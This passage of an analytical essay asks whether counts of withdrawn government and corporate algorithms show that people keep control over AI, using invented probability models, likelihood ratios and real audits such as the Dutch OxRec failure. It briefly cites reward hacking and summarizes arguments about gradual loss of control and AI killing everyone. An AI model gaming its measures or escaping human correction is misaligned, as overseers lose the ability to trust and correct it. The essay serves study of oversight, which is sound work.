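Diffuse harms are sometimes recorded too. Addiction or compulsive use was the most common type of psychological harm in Jiao and colleagues' data, with 79 cases, ahead of self-harm with 69. Johnson and colleagues include a campaign against software that helps landlords raise rents, even though a tenant whose rent goes up has no obvious reason to suspect an algorithm. These cases rule out the strongest version of the argument, that slow or thinly spread harm never comes to light.

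The recorded cases don't show that slow harm reliably comes to light. Jiao and colleagues describe in detail the case of a fourteen-year-old who formed an attachment to a companion chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. They observe that no single message has to cross a safety threshold for such a relationship to end in harm. The harm in this case became public through the death. A child who spent the same months with a chatbot and became lonelier would probably not appear in any database.

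People can also act before they detect any harm. The 18 advance bans and moratoriums in Redden and colleagues' list stopped police and other agencies from using a technology because of what it might do, although in some places officers may already have tried it through services like Clearview. Missouri published its plan for a home care algorithm early enough for critics to test it on real patients, and abandoned it before it cut anyone's hours. But to act this early, people have to know about the system in advance and imagine what would go wrong, which is easier with a camera that recognizes faces than with a scoring model inside a bank.

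People may have noticed a harm even if it is missing from the databases. Jiao and colleagues' scheme has categories for the energy that AI uses and the air pollution it causes, and no incident fell into either. People know about both from electricity bills and pollution monitors, which don't depend on a victim or a reporter. For harms that are too common or too private for incident reports, Mengesha and colleagues likewise recommend surveying the population or getting data from the companies that run the systems.

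The filters explain why the signs of gradual failure that Grue_Slinky expected might be missing from lists of incidents and withdrawals, but not why surveys, official statistics and independent audits would miss them too. Christiano's account offers an explanation, since he expects the measures themselves to go wrong. If every measure went wrong at once, no evidence could count against his account, but if only some have gone wrong so far, researchers should be able to find places where an independent survey and an official figure have started to disagree.

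## The case that the lists miss ordinary corrections

The lists miss corrections for the same reasons they miss harms. An agency that drops a tool because it never worked has little reason to announce it, and few reporters would cover it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, observes that organizations quietly discard some AI systems and drop others because a vendor pulls out or the costs no longer make sense. If repairs, retirements and cancellations often happen without public controversy, people have more control over algorithms than the lists suggest.

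### Tools dropped early, or because they didn't work

The Data Justice Lab's list includes some corrections of this kind, although its compilers relied on expert tips and public documents. Agencies stopped about a fifth of the 61 systems during development or after a pilot, before full use. The advance bans and moratoriums usually drew publicity. In nine cases on the list, city councils passed ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning by civil society groups.

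Redden and colleagues also recorded what influenced each decision. Most cases had more than one influence.

| Influence on the decision | Cases (of 61) |
| --- | --- |
| Officials or politicians doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticized it or protested | 26 |
| Reporters investigated or criticized it | 24 |
| Someone took legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
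| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |
| Officials had problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The company stopped offering it | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The most common influence, in 31 of the 61 cases, was doubt about whether the system did what its designers meant it to do. (Agencies also cancelled 31 systems after putting them into use, but these are not the same 31 cases.) In at least 11 of the 61 cases, neither protest nor critical reporting played a part. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, the authorities asked outsiders to review PRECOBS, a predictive policing system they were trying out, and the review helped them decide not to adopt it.

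Governments probably decide against these systems much more often than the lists show, since, as Redden and colleagues note, it is hard to find out where governments use them, let alone where they decide against one.

### What an official inventory records

The US government keeps a record that depends less on publicity. Federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI, and the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to include the ones they have given up. An agency marks a use as retired if it listed that use the year before and has since stopped developing or using it.

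Agencies had retired roughly 9 percent of the approximately 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a rebuilt version of the official file, lists 314 retired uses out of 3,611. This percentage understates the retirement rate because the total includes uses added since the year before. The 2024 inventory is a better base because every retired use should already have appeared in it. It had about 2,130 entries, based on figures in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), so agencies retired about one use in seven.

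The Department of Veterans Affairs gave up far more, retiring 72 AI uses from its 2024 inventory, according to Nextgov's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). That was nearly a third of the 229 uses that MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports were in the inventory.

One government therefore recorded about five times as many retirements in a single inventory as the Data Justice Lab found cancellations in its search of several countries. The comparison is loose, because a "use" can be much smaller than the systems on the Data Justice Lab's list, or can be a project that never reached anyone. More than 1,400 entries in the 2025 inventory were still in development or on order.

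OMB's inventory form also asks what problem the AI is meant to solve, who built it and what data it uses, but not when or why an agency retired it. A use that an agency dropped because it discriminated would look the same as one whose contract ran out. Agencies have to report each retirement only once and may then leave it out, so the latest inventory shows only one year's retirements. A pilot that began and ended between two inventories doesn't have to appear. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't take part.

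Some uses may also disappear from the inventories without anyone marking them as retired. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name, leaving perhaps half of the 2024 entries unmatched. Agencies may have renamed or merged these, or moved them to a separate list of common commercial tools. Not every agency uses the identifiers that would show what happened to them. GAO, the congressional auditor, also found incomplete or inaccurate data in the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies.

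A rule that took effect in April 2026 could have produced retirements that were clearly corrections. It required agencies either to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses of AI, meaning those that serve as the main basis for important decisions, or to stop those uses. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, in some cases by removing the high-impact label. An agency that removes the label no longer has to do either.

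Some agencies had reclassified uses before that. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety but did not label high-impact in 2025. Nine of them were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. That may be accurate for many of them, but relabeling a tool doesn't make it safer for the people it affects.

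### Repair in place of withdrawal

Owners can also correct a system without withdrawing it. Epic, which sells hospital software, had a model in several hundred US hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Johnson and colleagues report that after independent researchers found flaws in the model, Epic released a second version that used different inputs and predicted a different outcome. Epic also advised each hospital to train the model on its own data. A count of withdrawals would leave out this large, public correction.

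The 16 algorithms still in use among Johnson and colleagues' 40 cases aren't necessarily failures of control, since an owner may have fixed an algorithm that critics wanted withdrawn. Some owners try to fix a system before they withdraw it. After users began testing Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm for racial bias, the company promised to fix it, but eventually stopped using it.

People who work with an algorithm can also correct it one decision at a time, and no list of reversals would include these corrections. Social workers who use AI to screen calls about children can override its scores, and research that Johnson and colleagues cite found that these overrides can reduce disparities in the final decisions. Some Amazon delivery drivers put stickers over the AI cameras that were monitoring them.

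Repairing a tool helps only if the problem is that it does its job badly. Johnson and colleagues point out that a more accurate surveillance system could still speed up the separation of families.

### Whose losses lead to a correction

This is good evidence that organizations can stop or change a tool that disappoints them. It is much weaker evidence that they correct harm to outsiders, because a tool can hurt outsiders while doing what its owner wants. A landlord whose software raises rents as advertised, for example, has no business reason to drop it. Johnson and colleagues found that the stated purpose of some home care algorithms was to reduce Medicaid spending, and the stated purpose of software for landlords was to maximize their returns. Some owners welcomed automation because they felt leasing agents or nurses had "too much empathy" to raise rents or cut care hours.

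The interests of owners and outsiders sometimes coincide. A fraud detector that accuses innocent people also wastes investigators' time, and officials worried about privacy, fairness or discrimination in 13 of the Data Justice Lab's cases. Quiet correction probably removes a good deal of harm as a by-product. But an agency can also collect money from people it wrongly accuses, as an Australian agency did for years under Robodebt, and in such cases the pressure to stop has to come from outside.

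Routine retirement also fits Christiano's account, since the trial and error he describes includes dropping tools that miss their targets. A government that retires a seventh of its AI uses in a year might simply be getting quicker at finding the ones that improve its figures.

The retirements are some evidence against the worry that organizations get locked in to particular tools. Lock-in to AI in general is a separate matter, since the number of uses agencies reported rose by 69 percent in the same year. Some of this growth came only from changes in reporting, as when NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects. But the government would have added about 1,000 uses even without NASA. Agencies can therefore discard many individual tools while coming to depend more on AI overall.

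### Withdrawals that undid less than they seem to

Quiet corrections make a reversal count too low, but withdrawals that leave much of the harm in place make it too high. One example is the withdrawal of the algorithm that set A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic had closed schools. A-levels are exams that many students in England take at the end of secondary school, and schools in more than 160 countries also use them. For *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh about what happened there.

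The exam boards asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject, with no ties. The algorithm then adjusted the grades, partly based on each school's past results. The adjusted grades came out on August 11, and students in many countries protested. Six days later, Cambridge International, one of the two boards that run the exams in Bangladesh, announced that nobody would get a grade lower than the teacher's estimate.

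That decision removed the algorithm but kept the grades that teachers had prepared for it, and nobody reassessed the students. Teachers had ranked students without ties because the algorithm required it, and all 14 said they would have graded differently without that requirement. Ehsan and colleagues call this kind of lasting effect an algorithmic imprint.

The boards' instructions also suited Bangladesh badly. They based grades on past performance, but students there tend to do most of their studying in the last month or two before an exam, and teachers mark practice exams harshly to make students work. Many schools had no thorough records of past work, so some told students to work through old exam papers online, and many students copied from the answer keys.

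It is less clear how much harm the imprint did. None of the 33 students ended up with a lower grade after the change, and most people were happy with the results. The teachers' answers also came about a year or more later, in response to a hypothetical question. Still, the case complicates the idea that the British government could reverse course easily because it had teachers' grades to fall back on. In Bangladesh, at least, the algorithm had already influenced teachers' grades.

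Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for what remains after a withdrawal. It includes false scores that stay in people's records, routines built around the tool, and the loss of skills among staff who relied on it. The evidence for some of this is thin. Amazon's hiring tool is one of Frimpong's two main cases, but Frimpong acknowledges that there is no independent account of how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring. A reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018, after Amazon had given up on the original.

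The other case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that flagged childcare benefit claims as possible fraud and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. More than 1,600 children were taken from their homes as an indirect result. Johnson and colleagues write that the government paid €30,000 to every family it had falsely accused. But according to government reports from 2021 that Frimpong cites, fewer than half of the recognized victims had been paid by then, so payment was at best slow. Idaho did better when it stopped using its home care algorithm, because the settlement guaranteed people their original budgets.

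Some withdrawn systems come back. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product, and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing." Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ShotSpotter's maker still maintained versions of PredPol's algorithms. Facebook stopped using facial recognition on its main site, but Ehsan and colleagues note that the technology was still in use on other platforms the company owned.

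Johnson and colleagues observe that the law seldom holds vendors responsible for the harm their tools cause, so vendors have little reason to stop selling a tool when one customer drops it. That customer's withdrawal does end the harm, but only for the people its decisions affected.

A reversal count is therefore wrong in both directions, and the errors may not cancel. Suppose a list records 20 withdrawals, all of harmful systems, but five of those systems came back under another name. Suppose it also misses 80 quiet retirements, 78 of them of useless but harmless tools. People then stopped 100 systems, five times as many as the list records, but ended the harm from only 17. If ten of the quiet retirements had been of harmful systems instead of two, people would have ended the harm from 25, and the list's count of 20 would have been too low by that measure as well. We can't determine from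 the federal inventory which case is closer to the truth, because agencies don't have to report why they retired a system.

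## What a reversal count can establish

A list of withdrawn algorithms leaves out harms that nobody noticed and corrections that nobody announced. A small probability model shows how much the unnoticed harms affect any argument based on the number of entries.

### From harms to entries

Treat each harmful system as one harm. It has to get through every step from being noticed to being listed, so the chance of an entry is

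P(noticed) × P(traced | noticed) × P(publicized | traced) × P(withdrawn | publicized) × P(listed | withdrawn)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second factor, for example, is the chance that people trace a harm to the system once they have noticed it. Some kinds of harm get through more easily than others, so the expected number of entries is

*N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂ + …

where *N*₁ is the number of harms of the first kind, *p*₁ is the chance that one of them gets through every step, and so on.

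Even with only two kinds of harm, there are four unknowns and one observed count. Wald could work backward from the planes that returned because he knew how many had taken off, but nobody knows the corresponding number for algorithms.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate the expected loss from an automated system with the same kind of product, multiplying the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure does harm at a given level of automation, and the average size of the loss. Their main example shows the problem with working backward from an observed loss to one of these factors. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after installing software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah put the chance that a failure does harm at 0.9 and the firm's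 maximum exposure at $500 million, and infer from the loss that each such deployment had about a 98 percent chance of failing.

But one loss can't determine three factors, since half the chance of failure and twice the exposure would give the same $440 million. The example also starts from a deployment that became famous because it went wrong. If the firm had faced a 98 percent chance of disaster every time it installed software, it would presumably have failed before 2012.

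### Different worlds, same list

Suppose that harms are either sharp, like a sudden cut in someone's care, or diffuse. All the numbers in this example are invented. People notice 80 percent of sharp harms, trace 80 percent of those to the system, publicize half of what they trace, and get half of the publicized systems withdrawn. For diffuse harms the figures are 10, 20, 25 and 40 percent. To keep things simple, researchers list every withdrawal that gets this far. The chances of an entry are then

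sharp: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16

diffuse: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.002

A sharp harm is 80 times as likely as a diffuse one to reach the list, though it is at most eight times as likely to pass any single step.

Now compare three possible worlds.

| | World A | World B | World C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp harms | 200 | 200 | 225 |
| Diffuse harms | 50 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Expected entries from sharp harms | 32 | 32 | 36 |
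| Expected entries from diffuse harms | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Expected count | 32.1 | 36 | 36 |

World B has 40 times as many diffuse harms as World A, and its expected list is only four entries longer.

Suppose a researcher counts 34 reversals. To compare worlds A and B, we need the chance of that count in each. Statisticians often model counts of separate events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count from the average. If the average is *m*, the chance of exactly 34 is *e*⁻ᵐ*m*³⁴/34!, or about 6.5 percent in both worlds.

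Dividing one of these chances by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. A ratio of 10 means that the observation was ten times as likely on the first hypothesis, and it turns even odds into odds of ten to one. With the figures that fit Shulman's view, in which people either keep control or lose nearly all of it, a single reversal had a likelihood ratio of 9. Here the ratio is

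(36/32.1)³⁴ × *e*⁻³·⁹ ≈ 1.00

so anyone who thought A and B equally likely before seeing the list should still think so afterward.

I chose 34 because it falls between the two averages. A count of 25 would favor A by nearly three to one, and a count of 45 would favor B by about three and a half to one. But even if B were true, a count high enough to favor it by ten to one (55 or more) would occur less than one time in a hundred. Real counts are probably even less informative, because the Poisson distribution assumes that events are independent. Jiao and colleagues warn that a single platform or product can generate many of the incidents they counted, and one city's ban on facial recognition may encourage other cities to do the same.

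A longer record could distinguish World A from World B if the chances at each step stayed fixed and someone knew them exactly. Neither condition is realistic. If people got 55 percent of the algorithms with publicized sharp harms withdrawn instead of 50 percent, World A's expected count would rise from 32.1 to 35.3, most of the way to World B's.

The count cannot distinguish B from C at all, even though one world has 2,000 diffuse harms and the other has none. Their expected counts are the same, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 whatever number the researcher finds and however long she counts.

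She could do better by sorting the entries by type of harm. World B should produce about four entries for diffuse harms and World A almost none, so a list without any would favor A by about 49 to one. But that ratio depends on each diffuse harm having a 0.002 chance of producing an entry. We'd expect four entries from 2,000 diffuse harms with that chance, and also from 40 harms with a chance of 0.1 or 40,000 with a chance of 0.0001. Sorting gives her two totals instead of one, and each is still the product of two unknowns, the number of harms and the chance that a harm produces an entry. The real lists are harder still to interpret because they include tools that agencies dropped for being useless, not because of a harm.

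### What the net can't catch

The physicist Arthur Eddington illustrated this kind of problem with a story, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes*, about a scientist who studies fish. The scientist casts a net into the sea, examines his catch, and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller ones, which the net isn't made to catch. The scientist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish."

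Eddington used the story to argue that some laws of nature reflect how people observe, though people usually tell it against the scientist. The catch stood for the knowledge that makes up physical science. In *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*, the philosopher C. D. Broad wrote that the scientist should say only that "No fish that I can catch" will be smaller than a certain length. Someone who had measured the holes in the net could have worked that out without going fishing.

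Much of what we seem to learn from the reversal lists may be predictable from how researchers compile them. For example, the harms on them will mostly be ones that people noticed and could trace to a system. Redden and colleagues' finding about press coverage, lawsuits and reviews is also partly predictable.

The philosopher Elliott Sober analyzed the net example using likelihoods. Someone nets ten fish from a lake, and all of them are more than ten inches long. One hypothesis is that every fish in the lake is that long, and another is that half of them are. If the net took fish of any size at random, this catch would be certain on the first hypothesis and have a chance of about one in a thousand on the second, so it would strongly favor the first. But if the net's holes are ten inches wide, every fish caught will be long on either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the catch favors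 neither.

The same reasoning applies if the fish are harmful algorithms. One hypothesis is that people withdraw all of them, and another is that people withdraw half. Under either hypothesis, a list of withdrawals contains only withdrawn systems, so a long list of successes can't favor the first. The number of entries could still help if we knew how many harmful systems there had been.

Sober also took up the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. In one of his examples, two living species may share an ancestor. If they do, intermediate creatures should once have existed, and finding a fossil of one would support the shared ancestor. Failing to find one counts against it, but perhaps by very little. Suppose that if the creatures existed, there is only a 1 percent chance that one left a fossil that someone has found. The search then had a 99 percent chance of failing if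 they existed and was certain to fail if they didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. The slogan is false if it means that a failed search is never evidence, but it is a fair warning about searches that would probably have failed anyway.

### Looking again, and looking at random

Ecologists often miss animals when they count them, so they have had to separate how many there are from how easily people spot them. *N*c*-mixture occupancy model* (2023) explains that the standard method for estimating how widely a species occurs can't tell a scarce, conspicuous animal from a common, elusive one, even with several visits to each place. N-mixture models, which ecologists introduced to overcome this problem, can tell them apart. The one in *spAbundance* (2023), a paper on software for such surveys, treats each count as the animals an observer saw out of the true number, with some probability of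 seeing each one. The model can't separate the number of animals from the probability of seeing them unless observers visit at least some places more than once.

Variation among the repeated counts helps separate the number of animals from the chance of seeing each one. Suppose an observer has a 0.2 chance of seeing each of 100 frogs in one pond and a 0.8 chance of seeing each of 25 frogs in another. Her counts average 20 at both ponds, but they typically differ from that average by about four at the first and about two at the second. After enough visits, she can tell which pond has more frogs. This works only if no frogs enter or leave the ponds between visits.

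Reversal lists have no such second visit, because people usually withdraw a system only once and later editions of a list mostly repeat earlier ones. Researchers could instead examine a random sample of systems.

Suppose each invented world has 10,000 systems in use, each with at most one harm. Auditors pick 100 systems at random and detect a diffuse harm half the time when there is one. In World A, 50 systems do diffuse harm, so on average the auditors pick 0.5 of them and detect 0.25. In World B, 2,000 do, so on average they pick 20 and detect 10.

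The audit can distinguish world A from world B, which the list could not. Finding no diffuse harm would favor A by more than 10,000 to one, and finding five cases would favor B by about 6,000 to one. Up to two cases would favor A, and three or more would favor B. In either world, the result would favor the wrong world fewer than three times in 1,000.

A random audit works because its chance of reaching a harmful system doesn't depend on whether anyone has complained. A list of 34 reversals, each of which may have taken years of campaigning, is weaker evidence about diffuse harm than a hundred random checks would be.

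Auditors need permission to examine systems, and they can't draw a random sample without a register of them. That register would be hard to compile if other agencies are as slow to produce records as the states that Osman and colleagues asked. The audit also assumes that auditors can recognize a diffuse harm. If they can't, the figure of one half is far too high.

### Why a rising count is ambiguous

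Counts of AI incidents, unlike counts of reversals, come out every year, and people often read their rise as growing harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures from the Stanford AI Index, a yearly report on the field, of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It presents them as an acceleration of documented harm and a sign that deployment is outrunning the means of making AI safe. It also argues that the figures severely underestimate the real total. But if most incidents go unreported, a change in the reported share could explain the whole rise. For example, a hypothetical 1,490 incidents a year would produce 149 reports if people reported 10 percent of them and 362 if they reported about 24 percent.

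A raw count depends on how much a system is used, how much harm each use does, and how likely someone is to report the harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for conversations in which US users sought help from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage the user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

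| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of these conversations | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations grew much less than the number of database entries, which rose sixfold, and each conversation became safer. The number of entries per harmful conversation rose more than threefold. Part of the rise in entries isn't about particular people, since three of the 12 entries in 2025 came from safety tests and three more were general accounts that covered many cases.

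The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues had figures only from OpenAI and assumed they held for every chatbot. They applied a share of users that OpenAI published in October 2025 to both years, so the threefold rise in conversations only reflects growth in the number of users. The fall in harmful replies depends on OpenAI's own judgment of which replies were undesirable. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and one and a half in the exposure estimates, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use was growing while harm per use fell at 59 percent, and the probability that both were growing at 10 percent. The remaining 31 percent was inconclusive.

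They also argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals, because a bias that stays the same cancels out when we divide one year's count by another's. If reporters pick up one harm in a thousand every year, twice the reports means twice the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, gives reasons to doubt that the bias stays the same. Public interest in AI brings in more reports as use grows, which makes use look more harmful than it is. As AI becomes routine, reporters may lose interest in each case, which makes use look less harmful than it is. A company that puts more work into detecting misuse finds more of it. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers' interest in AI as well as on the harm to their clients, and lawsuits helped bring about several of the best-known reversals.

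Some of this can be adjusted for in principle. The model in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines reports with estimates of use, a correction for reporting delays, and Google search trends as a measure of public attention. The search data are meant to identify increases that come from publicity alone. But people also search for a subject because something has gone wrong, so adjusting for searches could remove part of a real increase.

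### The charge that the story is untestable

Believers in gradual failure can explain almost any list of withdrawn algorithms. They can read many reversals as the early repairs that Christiano expected, few reversals as a sign that people have stopped noticing or complaining, and a shortage of slow harms as what we'd expect if those harms are hard to see. The lists can't support the gradual-failure story unless some possible result would count against it.

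Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company that critics accuse of endangering the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained with present methods would end up with alien preferences and would kill everyone once they were more powerful than people. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about existing systems, not for evidence from a superintelligent AI that doesn't yet exist. They think that Yudkowsky and Soares only explain the evidence after it comes in.

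They compare the suspicion that friendly AI systems are hiding bad motives to the suspicion that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office means to poison everyone. A generous coworker and a poisoner would both bring cookies, so the cookies have a likelihood ratio near 1. We dismiss the suspicion because coworkers very rarely poison each other.

A list with few slow harms also leaves the odds of widespread diffuse harm roughly where they were. But those odds start much higher than the odds of a poisoning, since some slow harms, such as compulsive use of chatbots, are already on record. The cookie argument therefore doesn't justify dismissing hidden harm, though Barnett and colleagues rightly warn against inferring hidden harm from the scarcity of slow harms on the lists.

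Christiano's story also meets their own standard better than the story they attack. They consider future risks most plausible when existing systems already show them, and one of their two examples is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its task in a way its designers didn't intend. A police force that reduces complaints by suppressing them does the same thing on a larger scale.

One commenter on the essay defended arguing from logic alone, because the dangerous behavior might not appear until AI is far more capable. Someone who believes in gradual failure can use this defense for the final stage, when people can no longer undo anything. But it is weak for the earlier stages, when the measures that institutions rely on are supposed to be drifting away from what people want, because that drift should leave evidence that somebody could look for.

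So the story must predict what an audit would find before anyone does one, and a failed search must then count against it. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, give the example of Vulcan, a planet that some astronomers thought was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it, didn't find it, and concluded that it didn't exist, which was reasonable if their search would probably have found such a planet.

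If a search is more likely to find a diffuse harm in World B than in World A, it is less likely to find none in World B. Anyone who counts each newly discovered slow harm as support for the gradual story must therefore lower their confidence in it, at least slightly, each time a search finds none.

How much evidence an audit provides depends on how well it detects harms. If the auditors in the invented example detected only 1 percent of diffuse harms instead of half, they should expect 0.005 finds in World A and 0.2 in World B. Finding nothing would then favor A by only about 1.2 to one. A defender of the gradual story may well believe that audits are this weak, but has to say so before the results come in. Auditors could also measure their own detection rate by slipping a few systems with known faults into the sample and counting how many they catch.

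An audit that found no faults would be evidence against Christiano's scenario, in which systems do well on their measures while failing at the goals those measures stood for. It would be much weaker evidence against the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, since the drift they describe doesn't need faulty systems. If they are right, governments should come to depend less on taxes from people's work, or public services should improve while citizens' votes have less effect on policy. A researcher could look for either change without examining any algorithms.

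Optimists should also say what reversal count would be evidence against human control. If many reversals show that people are correcting harmful systems and few reversals show that there is little to correct, no list could ever count against control. Grue_Slinky did better by expecting visible signs of gradual failure by 2019 if that story were true, and taking their absence as evidence against it. It remains unclear whether people were looking in a way that would have found those signs.

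### The three claims again

The claim that people were able to reverse some systems passes every test in this section, because a single real reversal is enough to prove it. The only risk is that an entry on the list wasn't really a reversal.

A count of reversals provides almost no support for the reliability claim, that people usually reverse harmful systems. About 13 percent of harms lead to a listed reversal in World A, about 1.6 percent in World B, and 16 percent in World C. Counting quiet corrections would raise all three figures by an unknown amount. A researcher with a list of 34 entries cannot tell which figure applies.

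Johnson and colleagues' 60 percent figure is a rough estimate of one factor in the chain, the chance of withdrawal once a harm is public. It may be too high, since they chose well-documented cases and successful campaigns are probably better documented than those that fade away. It also doesn't cover the earlier steps, where most of the diffuse harms in the invented example drop out.

A steady count can mislead about the persistence claim, that people will still be able to reverse such systems later. Suppose the number of sharp harms doubles from 200 to 400 while the chance that a publicized system gets withdrawn falls by half, from 0.5 to 0.25. If nothing else changes, the expected number of entries from sharp harms stays at 32. The yearly total would be the same even though people would be half as likely to get a known harm stopped. But the share of campaigns that succeed would fall by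 half, so researchers who want to know whether control is lasting should follow up every campaign, including the ones that fail.

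## How much harm goes unrecorded

The auditors in the invented example could tell the two worlds apart because they examined systems whether or not anyone had complained. In a few real audits, auditors have come close to that by picking systems because a mistake in them would matter, and then checking how well each one worked.

### Audits that didn't wait for a complaint

In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that nine government organizations were using. Three met all of the court's basic requirements and six did not. The court had drawn up these requirements the year before because the government had no such list. It chose the algorithms for their effect on citizens and businesses and for the risk of careless use, and it wanted a mix of policy areas and types of algorithm. One matched traffic fines to license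 plates, another helped award housing benefits, and a third decided whether people were medically fit to drive.

Six of the nine organizations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The office responsible for identity documents had outsourced its algorithm for judging passport photographs and could not check for itself that the judgments were right. The police did not check for bias in their Crime Anticipation System, which predicted where and when crime would occur.

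These are weaknesses in supervision, and the court did not count how many people the weaknesses had harmed. An algorithm that nobody has checked for bias may still be unbiased. The court also chose algorithms it thought carried the most risk, so the share of failures among all government algorithms is probably lower than six in nine. Even with a random sample of nine, the result would be compatible with any true share between about 30 and 93 percent.

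The minister responsible for digitization acted on the findings at once. But the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the response of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because it seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. The police kept the Crime Anticipation System for another three and a half years. Its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, gives an end date of December 2025, ten years after the system started, and says only that the police decided to phase it out after a regular evaluation.

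According to the entry, the system divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 meters. For each square, it counted recent crimes of a given type in or around the square and known suspects living nearby, and estimated the chance of another such crime soon. The register lists as a drawback that the police records came from citizens' reports, so a lack of reports didn't always mean that a neighborhood needed no extra police. The system therefore had its own visibility bias.

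The justice minister later told parliament that the system's practical benefit had remained unclear, according to Gemeente.nu's *Politie stopte met algoritme voor criminaliteitsvoorspelling in buurten*. He said that the police had received no reports of actual discrimination, although Amnesty International had raised concerns about it. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the system didn't discriminate, because someone whom an officer stopped in a highlighted square would have had no way of knowing about the map. The system may well have been harmless, but the police hadn't checked when the court asked, and the public explanations for dropping it don't mention bias.

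The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 government organizations, which reported that they were using or had used 433 AI systems. The report found that the organizations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems and had an incentive to classify systems as low risk. Only 5 percent, or about 22 systems, appeared in the Algorithm Register. A random sample from the register would have missed the other 95 percent, and agencies that register their systems may also manage them more carefully.

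### Seven years of wrong scores

Dutch probation officers, who advise judges and prosecutors about suspects and offenders, have used an algorithm called OxRec since 2018 to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. In 2025 the justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, audited algorithms for the first time, starting with the probation service. The service's four algorithms for predicting reoffending weren't in the public register, so the inspectorate made its own inventory of the service's algorithms and examined those four closely. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) ("risky use of algorithms"), concludes that OxRec had not made a single correct prediction since the service began using it.

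The OxRec software had three defects. In one, someone had swapped formulas, according to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026). As a result of the defects, the software never calculated the probability that its designers intended, though it often still put the person in the right risk category. The inspectorate estimated from computer simulations that about 21 percent of people would have been in a different category with correct software, usually a higher one. (The press release rounds this up to about a quarter.) The probation service uses OxRec about 44,000 times a year, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), so something like 9,000 assessments a year put a person in the wrong category.

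We can't tell how many people were worse off as a result, because the inspectorate did not study how much the scores changed the officers' advice or how much weight judges gave to that advice. The lack of complaints is unsurprising, since a suspect whom the software rates as safer than he is has no reason to object, and if he reoffends, his victim will not know that the score existed. The method was public and fairly simple, but that does not seem to have helped, since the errors were in the software.

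Probation officers might have noticed that the scores looked wrong. They were supposed to use OxRec only to support their own judgment, but an internal podcast told them that their judgment alone was no better than tossing a coin. The service also didn't teach them enough about how the algorithm worked for them to recognize an unreliable score.

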